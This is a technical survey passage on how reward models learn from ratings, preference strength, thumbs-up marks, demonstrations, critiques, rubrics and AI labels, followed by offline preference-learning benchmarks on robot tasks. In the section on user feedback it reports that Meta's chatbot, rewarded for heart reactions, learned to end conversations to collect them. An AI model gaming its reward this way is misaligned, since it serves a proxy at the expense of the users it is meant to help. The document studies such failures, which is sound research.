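### Ratings

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both ratings and pairwise choices for the same responses. Annotators rated each of two responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better one, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and wrote a short justification.

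To learn from ratings, a reward model minimises the squared error,

loss = (r(x, y) − rating)².

The researchers trained 70-billion-parameter Llama models with this loss and with three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. The table shows their scores on RewardBench.

| Labels | Trained from the language model | Trained from the rating model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | – |
| Comparisons | 91.5 | 92.7 |
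| Comparisons with a margin for strength | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Comparisons weighted by strength | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Ratings beat plain comparisons by 1.5 points, but comparisons weighted by strength of preference did almost as well as ratings, and using both kinds of label worked best. The researchers picked checkpoints by their RewardBench scores, so differences of about a point may mean little. The rating models also took three times as much computation to train as the comparison models.

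Training on ratings gives a reward model's scores a fixed zero point, which training on comparisons leaves arbitrary. A predicted 4 means perfectly helpful and a 0 means not helpful, whatever the prompt, so a team can discard every response below 2. The best comparison model's scores ran from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response scoring −15 was as likely to be the winner as the loser. RewardBench doesn't measure this advantage of ratings, because it tests only whether a model can order two responses.

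Five levels are coarse, though. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues also turned the ratings into artificial comparisons and trained a policy on them with DPO. Its win rate on AlpacaEval was 32.6%, compared with 40.4% for a policy trained on the real comparisons and 38.1% for the starting model.

Ratings also depend on how people give them. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators rated responses one at a time and also in pairs. The results were inconsistent for 58% of 500 comparisons. That figure probably includes cases where one method produced a tie, since reversed orders alone are unlikely to be so common. The NVIDIA ratings matched the annotators' choices much more closely, with a correlation of 0.90, perhaps because the same people saw both responses throughout.

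### Saying how much better

Asking labellers how strongly they prefer a response adds little work, because they have already read both. One way to use the answer is the margin loss that Meta introduced for Llama 2, −ln σ(gap − m), where the gap is the winner's score minus the loser's and m is 1, 2 or 3 for increasing strength. Another is the weighted loss, −m ln σ(gap), which has the same effect as repeating each comparison m times in the data.

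If the gap is 1 and the labeller said "much better", the ordinary loss is 0.31, the weighted loss 0.94 and the margin loss 2.13. The margin loss is large even though the reward model ranks the responses correctly, and Wang and colleagues suggest that such a loss can push a model away from correct predictions.

Strength labels can also correct the majority-vote problem. In the earlier example, 60% of people slightly preferred A and 40% strongly preferred B, and the ordinary fit put A ahead by 0.4 points. If slight preferences get a weight of 1 and strong ones a weight of 3, the votes for A count for 0.6 and those for B for 1.2, so the fit puts B ahead by about 0.7 points. This works only if people mean roughly the same thing by "much better" and don't exaggerate to get their way.

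The weights and margins are guesses. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, let training choose the boundaries between levels instead. Their model sets

P(label above threshold t) = σ(gap − t),

where the gap is now the first response's score minus the second's. If the thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching negative ones for the other response, a gap of 1 gives those labels probabilities of 24%, 26% and 12%. The remaining 38% is divided between a tie (20%) and a preference for the other response (18%).

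They tested this on three language models, two datasets and two benchmarks. The version with matching positive and negative thresholds beat the three older ways of using strength in 7 of the 12 cases, so its advantage is modest. It made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data. Both counts may cover only part of the benchmark, because the new model's average accuracy of 84.3% would imply over 400 errors on the full set.

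Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the average score gap in those errors fell from 3.8 to 0.5, and conclude that the remaining mistakes are less confident. The drop may be partly an effect of scale, because their training penalises large thresholds, which probably shrinks all the scores, including those for correctly ranked pairs.

### Marking one response as good or bad

Ordinary users can give a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without reading a second one. A reward model can learn from these ratings as a classifier that predicts the probability p of a thumbs-up. Its loss is −ln p for a thumbs-up and −ln(1 − p) for a thumbs-down.

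*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) compared this with the standard method. The researchers took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, kept one response at random from each pair, and marked it good if it had won and bad if it had lost. A classifier trained on these labels was 3% less accurate on test pairs than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the complete pairs. The gap narrowed with more data and was marginal above 100,000 samples, which is five times the team's budget.

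*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* found that classifiers generally beat Bradley-Terry models on two further datasets, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, using labels simulated by a gold reward model. Those classifiers saw both responses from every pair, though. Both studies derived their labels from comparisons, so neither shows how well a reward model learns from people judging one response at a time.

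Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, trained the policy directly on the marks. Their loss uses a quantity u, which is ln[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] minus an estimate of the policy's KL divergence. With the default weights, the loss is 1 − σ(βu) for a good response and 1 − σ(−βu) for a bad one. Subtracting the KL divergence keeps training from making progress by moving the policy indiscriminately.

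This loss gives little weight to extreme examples. If a response is labeled good but βu is −5, its effect on the policy is about 150 times weaker than under a logistic loss. This helps when the label is wrong, but hurts when the label is correct and the example is hard to learn.

| Training for Mistral-7B | Win rate against reference answers |
|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | 60.0% |
| KTO on all responses | 65.2% |
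| KTO on one response per prompt | 63.1% |

GPT-4 judged these results, which have margins of error of about 3.6 points. The last version's lead over DPO could be chance, but matching DPO with 72% less data than the full set is impressive. KTO did much better than DPO on one maths test (53.5% against 40.0%) and about the same on general knowledge and coding. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when responses have already been marked good or bad individually, especially if there are more marks of one kind than the other. They expect DPO to do better on comparisons with little noise. They did not test KTO against RLHF with a learned reward model.

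Users' reactions are easy to collect, but users choose when to give them. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on heart reactions in Meta's chatbot, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. Adding this reward to the usual ones for helpfulness and safety raised the rate of heart reactions by up to 28% in live tests. But people often leave a heart when they finish a conversation, so the policy learned to end conversations. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the helpfulness reward fell.

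Labels are more reliable when a program can check the answer. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes outcome reward models, which learn to predict whether a solution's final answer is correct. They need no human comparisons, but a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning still counts as good. Process reward models avoid this by learning from a separate label for each step, which requires far more labelling.

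### Demonstrations

A demonstrator writes a good response instead of judging existing ones. The simplest use is imitation, which trains the policy with the loss −ln π(y | x) on each demonstrated response. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward behind the behaviour. For linear scores, it looks for weights θ such that

θ · [φ(x, y*) − φ(x, y′)] ≥ 0

for the demonstrated response y* and every alternative y′. If someone writes A, this implies that A is at least as good as B and C, but not which of B and C is better. A score of zero for everything also satisfies the condition, so the method needs further assumptions.

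*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons rule out more linear rewards than either demonstrations or corrections of an agent's behaviour. The proof allows comparisons between any two sequences of behaviour, even from different starting points. Chat labellers usually compare responses to the same prompt, which removes part of that advantage. The proof doesn't account for the time labelling takes, which favours comparisons because writing a good answer usually takes much longer than choosing one.

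Earlier results on language models favour adding comparisons to demonstrations. In both OpenAI's summary project and WebGPT, responses from systems that learned from comparisons beat human-written ones more than half the time. A system trained only to reproduce demonstrations would struggle to do that.

A demonstration can contain something the starting policy would never write. If all 40,000 of the team's responses get a certain kind of question wrong, comparisons can only show which wrong answer people prefer. A few hundred demonstrations before collection begins could fix that.

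### Six kinds of feedback in one experiment

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six types of feedback on ten simulated control problems: six movement tasks, such as running or swimming, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks. They trained each reward model on 10,000 examples, then used PPO to train an agent against it. They repeated this with five datasets.

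| Signal | What the simulated labeller provided | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a short piece of behaviour | Squared error |
| Comparison | The better of two pieces | Bradley-Terry |
| Demonstration | Expert behaviour, treated as better than random behaviour | Bradley-Terry |
| Correction | An expert's improvement on a given piece | Bradley-Terry |
| Description | The average reward for a group of similar situations and actions | Squared error |
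| Descriptive preference | The better of two such groups | Bradley-Terry |

Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations worked best on the swimming task. Other signals matched or beat comparisons on many tasks. When the researchers added noise, the rewards learned from descriptions changed least, while those learned from ratings and comparisons became noticeably less accurate. Moderate noise sometimes improved agents trained on corrections, possibly because it made the reward model less likely to fit tiny differences.

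Combining the signals was less successful. On one running task, averaging all six reward models matched the best single model, but on a walking task it did no better than a single signal did on average.

These results don't show that people should stop making comparisons, because a program with access to the true reward produced the labels and expert agents produced the demonstrations. The descriptions were averages of the true reward over thousands of groups, which no human could report so precisely. The experiment also matched the signals by number of examples rather than by human time. Metz and colleagues left language models to future work.

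### Written critiques and judges that reason in text

A critique explains why a response is better, which a pairwise choice can't do. A standard reward model can't use that explanation, but a language model can learn to write critiques and serve as the reward model. This is called a text-reasoning or generative reward model. It reads two responses, describes their strengths and faults, and then picks the better one.

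Simply imitating human critiques worked poorly in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The researchers trained a model to reproduce the annotators' justifications, which averaged about four sentences, and then give a verdict. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on the same comparisons scored 91.5. When trained to give only the verdict, it scored 90.0. The dataset was small and the annotators had little guidance on what to write, so better critiques might have helped more.

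Newer models usually learn by reinforcement learning. They write a critique and a verdict, and receive a reward if the verdict matches the human choice. With only two possible verdicts, a model can be right by luck or for a bad reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that a flawed critique accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 44% of those from one specialised model with 7 billion parameters.

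They therefore added a bonus for critiques that made the same main points as a human's. The reward is 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a correct one, and 1 + λ for a correct one with a matching critique, where λ is at most 1. Another language model judges whether the critiques match. Few datasets include human critiques, so the researchers also trained a model to predict the bonus for examples without them.

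The bonus raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model across seven test sets from 61.6% to 63.4%. (Wang and colleagues give the second figure as 64.8%, which doesn't match their individual results.) The effect on policies was larger. When four AI judges compared policies trained against the models with and without the bonus, the policy from the model with the bonus won 52% of comparisons and lost 39% on average. Training took 26% longer per step.

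The case for replacing a standard reward model is weaker. On the same test sets, three standard models with 8 billion parameters averaged 65.7% to 68.7%, better than the text-reasoning model of similar size. Among larger models, a text-reasoning model with 32 billion parameters reached 73.0% and a standard one with 70 billion reached 71.8%. The models were trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. It gives the team no reason to replace a standard 9-billion-parameter reward model.

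Text-reasoning models can also use hundreds of tokens per judgement, and those that compare responses in pairs need many judgements. *Think Before You Score* (2026), on reward models for image generation, also points out that a judge that changes which output it prefers when the two swap places is right in exactly one of the two orders. An accuracy of 80% could mean that a judge is right in both orders on 80% of pairs and wrong in both on the rest, or that it is right in both orders on 60% and in only one order on the other 40%.

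Critiques can teach a model to look for specific errors, which may help when labellers would otherwise overlook them. But the verdicts used in training still come from human choices, as do many of the test labels. If a persuasive mistake fools the labeller, both the choice and the critique can be wrong.

### Rubrics and AI labels

A rubric divides the judgement into separate criteria. For a medical prompt, an expert might assign 5 points for a correct dose, 3 for advising the user to see a doctor and 2 for plain language. A language model checks each criterion, and a response that meets only the first two gets 8 out of 10. The total can serve directly as the reward, so there may be no need to fit a reward model.

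Most of the human work goes into writing the criteria, and one rubric can grade any number of responses to its prompt. A rubric also makes the trade-offs explicit and discourages rewarding length for its own sake. But someone has to choose the points, and a quality that nobody listed gets no credit. Checking whether a higher total means a better answer usually requires human comparisons again. None of the experiments above compared rubrics with a pairwise reward model on the same prompts, so it is unclear how much rubrics would help a general chat project.

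With AI labels, a language model makes the pairwise choices instead of a person, so the reward model uses the same logistic loss. AI labels cost about a tenth as much as human labels in the sample budget for Skywork-Reward-V2. Strong models now judge fairly well without special training. GPT-5 matched 82.5% of the human choices in the HelpSteer3 test set, compared with 80.1% for the best of the three 8-billion-parameter standard models.

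A reward model trained on AI labels may learn the labelling model's preferences along with its knowledge. *HelpSteer2-Preference* compares its best model with an early Skywork model whose training data included GPT-4's judgements. The two scored within 2.2 points of each other on difficult chat tests labelled by people, but the Skywork model was 11 to 19 points ahead on tests labelled by GPT-4. The comparison didn't control for other differences between the models, but it suggests that tests with AI labels can exaggerate the benefit of training on AI labels.

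In the Skywork-Reward-V2 experiment, careful human checking improved the reward model far more than filtering by language models alone. AI labels spare people some of the repetition and fatigue of labelling, but people still need to provide judgements to guide and test the AI judge.

For its baseline, the team should keep pairwise choices and also record how strong each preference is. It can fit the standard model without the strengths and then use them in a second fit, with almost no extra work.

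| Signal | When it can beat a plain pairwise choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | The team needs one quality standard across prompts | Raters differ in strictness, and many responses tie |
| Strength labels | Some preferences matter much more than others | People use the levels differently |
| Good-or-bad marks | Feedback already comes one response at a time, or a program can check answers | Users choose when to respond, and checkers can miss bad reasoning |
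| Demonstrations | The starting policy rarely writes a good answer | Writing is slow, and imitation copies the writer's limits |
| Descriptions of behaviour | People can reliably judge whole groups of situations | The evidence comes only from simulations |
| Written critiques | The reward model reasons in text and needs to learn which faults matter | Critiques are expensive and can repeat the labeller's mistakes |
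| Text-reasoning reward models | The judge is large and has few responses to score | Training still relies on human choices, and judging is slow |
| Rubrics | Experts can list what a good answer must contain | The list can be incomplete and the grader can be wrong |
| AI labels | The team needs many labels and can check a sample | The reward model can copy the judge's biases |

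## Comparing methods on robot and simulation tasks

Much research on learning from preferences uses simulated robots and games instead of chatbots. A simulator can compute the true reward, so researchers can measure exactly how well each policy does. These tasks also need far fewer labels than the team's 20,000, and some robot experiments use only ten.

A robot takes many actions in a row, so people compare short clips of behaviour, usually 25 to 200 time steps long. The standard model gives each step a reward and adds them up:

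P(clip A over clip B) = σ(total r(s, a) over A − total r(s, a) over B),

where s is the robot's situation, or state, and a is the action it takes. In a 50-step clip, an average lead of 0.02 points per step adds up to 1 point, so people should prefer that clip 73% of the time. The label depends only on the totals, and the reward model has to work out which steps made the difference.

The offline version starts from a stored dataset of behaviour without rewards. Researchers fit a reward model to comparisons between clips from the dataset, then use it to assign a reward to every step. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on this labelled data. Researchers often use implicit Q-learning (IQL), which imitates the stored actions but gives more weight to those that seem to lead to higher rewards. "Offline" means that nobody collects new behaviour, but some methods still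 choose the pairs to compare one at a time and retrain after each label.

### From thousands of comparisons to ten

Christiano and colleagues (2017) needed 900 comparisons to teach a robot to backflip. With PEBBLE, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) tried to reduce the number of labels needed by letting the robot explore before anyone judged it and by relabelling its old experience. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) say that such methods work given thousands of comparisons or enough pretraining.

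Recent papers use very different numbers of preference pairs. Yang, Hu and colleagues (April 2026) used ten per task in *OPRIDE*. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (June 2026) used 2,000 in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, following what they describe as standard practice.

On some datasets, most of the 2,000 labels add little. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) used D4RL, a popular collection of stored behaviour, and scored policies on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. On walking and running tasks with human labels, policies trained with an earlier project's reward model and an offline algorithm called CQL had averaged 64.5 with 2,000 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the average was 59.4. The drop was larger with another offline algorithm, IQL, from 77.9 to 65.2. LEASE adds artificial clips from a learned simulator and labels them with the reward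 model. Using CQL, it scored 64.4 with 100 human comparisons and 63.6 with 20. The researchers attribute the small difference between these two scores mainly to the simplicity of D4RL's rewards.

### Do people judge the total or the decisions?

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people don't judge clips by total reward. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the standard model predicts an even split, but most people would surely prefer the clip where the robot approaches the goal.

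Knox and colleagues propose that people judge regret, which measures how far the decisions fell short of the best possible ones. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − [total reward in the clip + V(end)],

where V is the total reward that the best policy would collect from a given state. Here V(start) is −5. The robot that approaches the goal ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The other ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If the log-odds equal the difference in regret, people choose the first clip 98% of the time. When results depend on chance, regret uses expected values, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a poor decision even if the ticket wins.

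Knox and colleagues tested the regret model with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who compared clips from a delivery game on a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and different road surfaces carried small penalties. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than total reward did, and fitting rewards with the regret model led to better policies. But good decisions are easy to recognise in a small grid game. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the regret model is less suitable where labellers lack expertise, and they suspect that training or the labelling interface could lead people to judge by either regret or total reward.

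*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but researchers fit the standard model. The fitted "reward" then approximates each action's advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones. Hejna and colleagues prove that maximising the exact advantage still gives the best policy, so the standard baseline can work even though its assumption is wrong.

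The objection doesn't affect the team's single-response comparisons, because regret and total reward predict the same choices when both responses are complete and start from the same prompt. It could matter if labellers compared fragments of longer conversations.

### Training directly on regret

Contrastive preference learning (CPL) uses the regret model to train a policy without a reward model. In a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards varied behaviour, the best policy's advantage for an action equals α ln π(a | s), where α sets the value of variety. Substituting this into the regret model gives

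loss = −ln σ(α Σ γᵗ ln π(a | s) over the winner − α Σ γᵗ ln π(a | s) over the loser),

where t counts the steps and γ gives later steps less weight. DPO is a special case in which each clip is one step long and both start from the same state. CPL can also shift probability towards actions that nobody compared, as DPO can. To discourage this, Hejna and colleagues multiply the loser's term by a number between 0 and 1, which favours policies that stay close to the stored actions.

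CPL was tested on six tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm problems such as opening a drawer. A program labeled the comparisons by using an expert policy to estimate regret. With one comparison for every two clips, CPL outperformed the baseline, which learns a reward model and then runs IQL, on five of the six tasks. When the policies learned from images instead of exact positions, the two methods were about equal on most tasks, although CPL trained 1.6 times as fast.

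*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reported the opposite result on the same six tasks. CPL did worse than a reward model with IQL in 23 of 24 comparisons. Some of these comparisons used the same stored behaviour as Hejna and colleagues, but the labels came from a differently trained program and may have been noisier.

Cho and colleagues argue that CPL treats every clip as if the best policy had produced it. Their own method also takes into account which policy produced each clip. On a mixture of behaviour from two weak policies, with few comparisons per clip, it succeeded 66% of the time on average, compared with 58% for a reward model with IQL and 40% for CPL. CPL also lost when all the clips came from one policy, so mixed data can't be the whole explanation. In both studies, programs labelled the clips by regret, so neither study shows whether people judge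 clips that way.

Hejna and colleagues also used 100 or 500 human comparisons on each of four D4RL datasets. A reward model with IQL averaged 80, CPL averaged 85, and Preference Transformer, a reward model whose score for each step depends on the earlier steps in the clip, averaged 88. CPL did worst on a dataset that one person had labelled using rules set in advance, where it scored 48 and the reward model with IQL scored 72.

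### Rankings that depend on the benchmark

Other methods are designed to get more from each label. In listwise reward estimation (LiRE), people place clips in a ranked list. Ordering ten clips by binary search takes at most 25 judgements and gives 45 pairs.

OPRIDE chooses the pairs of clips on which two value functions, trained from separate reward models, disagree most. If one function puts clip A 6 points ahead of clip B and the other puts B 3 points ahead of A, the disagreement is 9. Value functions include future rewards, so the method avoids using labels on differences between actions that both lead to a dead end. OPRIDE also gives future rewards less weight where its value estimates vary most, to limit the harm from overestimating how good a behaviour is.

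Before it uses any labels, the June 2026 method learns from the stored behaviour which states tend to follow each action. It also trains one policy that can pursue many goals, depending on a list of numbers z in its input. It then uses the comparisons to help choose z, with a logistic loss that scores each clip by the similarity between its representation and z. The networks are also fine-tuned during this stage. The researchers derive the loss from a Bradley-Terry model with linear rewards, so the main change is in the features.

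The table compares these methods with OPRL, an ensemble of ordinary reward models that selects pairs on which its members disagree. Programs supplied all the labels. Meta-World scores are averaged over ten tasks and run from roughly 0 to 100. DeepMind Control Suite scores are averaged over 16 tasks and are out of about 1,000.

| Method | Meta-World, 10 comparisons | Control Suite, 2,000 comparisons |
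|---|---|---|
| OPRL | 30 | 375 |
| Preference Transformer | 31 | – |
| CPL | 57 | – |
| LiRE | 61 | 257 |
| OPRIDE | 67 | – |
| Reward-free representations | – | 701 |

LiRE scored twice as high as OPRL on Meta-World but well below it on the Control Suite. This may be partly because the Control Suite data came from robots that explored without a task. On the suite's four walker tasks, five older methods that learn from preferences in different ways all averaged between 233 and 254, so the data probably limited them more than their rewards did.

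Pretraining also explains much of the new method's lead. Yang, Hsu and colleagues tried an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model with the same pretrained networks. Across three kinds of robot, it averaged 617, compared with 387 for OPRL and 754 for the full method. Adding pretraining to the reward-model approach therefore gave more than 60% of the full method's improvement over OPRL.

The new method's advantage is less clear with human labels. With 100 human comparisons for each of two datasets in which a simulated hand turns a pen, the new method scored 70 and 89, while DPPO, an older method without a reward model, scored 76 and 75. On a button-pressing task with 200 human comparisons, the new method succeeded 71% of the time and LiRE succeeded 70% of the time. OPRIDE did better than OPRL on five Atari games with human labels, but 15 people each made 50 comparisons per game, far more than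 ten.

### High scores without a good reward

A policy can score well on some standard datasets even if the reward it was trained on is useless. Shin, Dragan and Brown, who developed OPRL, reported this problem in 2023, as did Li, Misra and colleagues in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Offline algorithms keep the policy close to the stored actions because they can't test any others. If a competent policy produced those actions, staying close to them is enough to do well, so training can give good results even when the reward is zero, random or the true reward with its sign reversed.

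Yang, Hu and colleagues ran these controls on seven Meta-World tasks. The table adds their results for OPRL and Preference Transformer with ten comparisons.

| Task | Zero | Random | Reversed | OPRL | Preference Transformer | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee-push | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 59.4 |
| Disassemble | 9.3 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 26.6 |
| Hammer | 38.1 | 46.1 | 22.6 | 16.4 | 30.2 | 50.3 |
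| Push | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 16.7 | 59.1 |
| Push-wall | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 7.4 | 74.8 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 34.3 | 51.3 | 45.4 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 78.5 |

Training with a reward of zero beat both OPRL and Preference Transformer on six of the seven tasks. OPRL averaged 12, lower than the 18 for the reversed reward. With only ten comparisons, the learned reward models usually produced worse policies than no reward did, so beating OPRL or Preference Transformer here is weak evidence that a method has learned a good reward.

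OPRIDE's average of 60, compared with 37 for zero reward, is better evidence. But the gain is uneven, at about 50 points on coffee-push and sweep and only 1.6 on push, which is well within the variation between runs. On soccer, the reversed reward did almost as well as OPRIDE, so that task hardly tests reward learning.

The researchers deliberately made their data difficult. Only 5% of the recorded attempts came from a competent scripted policy with some noise, compared with 100% in the earlier work by Li and colleagues. The other 95% came from a version of the policy that acted at random 80% of the time.

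The controls also need checking. A zero reward favours no action, so IQL trained on it should imitate the data. Yet in another OPRIDE experiment, a run labelled as imitation scored 1.2 on push, while the zero-reward run scored 57.5. The runs probably differed in some other way.

### Controls for a fair test

A comparison of reward-learning methods needs several controls besides equal labels and equal tuning.

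- Run the same offline algorithm on the same data with zero, random and reversed rewards. Also train a policy to imitate all the data, and another to imitate only the preferred clips. In the experiments by Cho and colleagues, imitation that emphasised preferred clips often beat CPL.
- Run it with the true reward as well, and report how much of the possible gain each method achieves: (learned − zero) / (true − zero). If zero reward scores 40, the true reward 80 and the learned reward 60, the method achieves half the gain. If the true reward scores only 42, the task can't distinguish good rewards from bad ones.
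- Give every method the same stored behaviour and, where possible, the same pretraining.
- Test each method on random pairs as well as pairs it chose itself. In seven OPRIDE tasks, choosing pairs by disagreement between reward models did no better than random choice (57 against 58), while choosing by value differences averaged 83. All three versions used the same adjustment to future rewards.
- Repeat at least part of the test with human labels. A scripted teacher that follows total reward or regret favours methods built on the same assumption.

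The chat team can easily adapt the random-reward control by shuffling the winners and losers in its training comparisons, fitting a second reward model, and training a policy against it with the same settings. If people like that policy as much as the one trained on the original comparisons, the improvement didn't come from the preferences.
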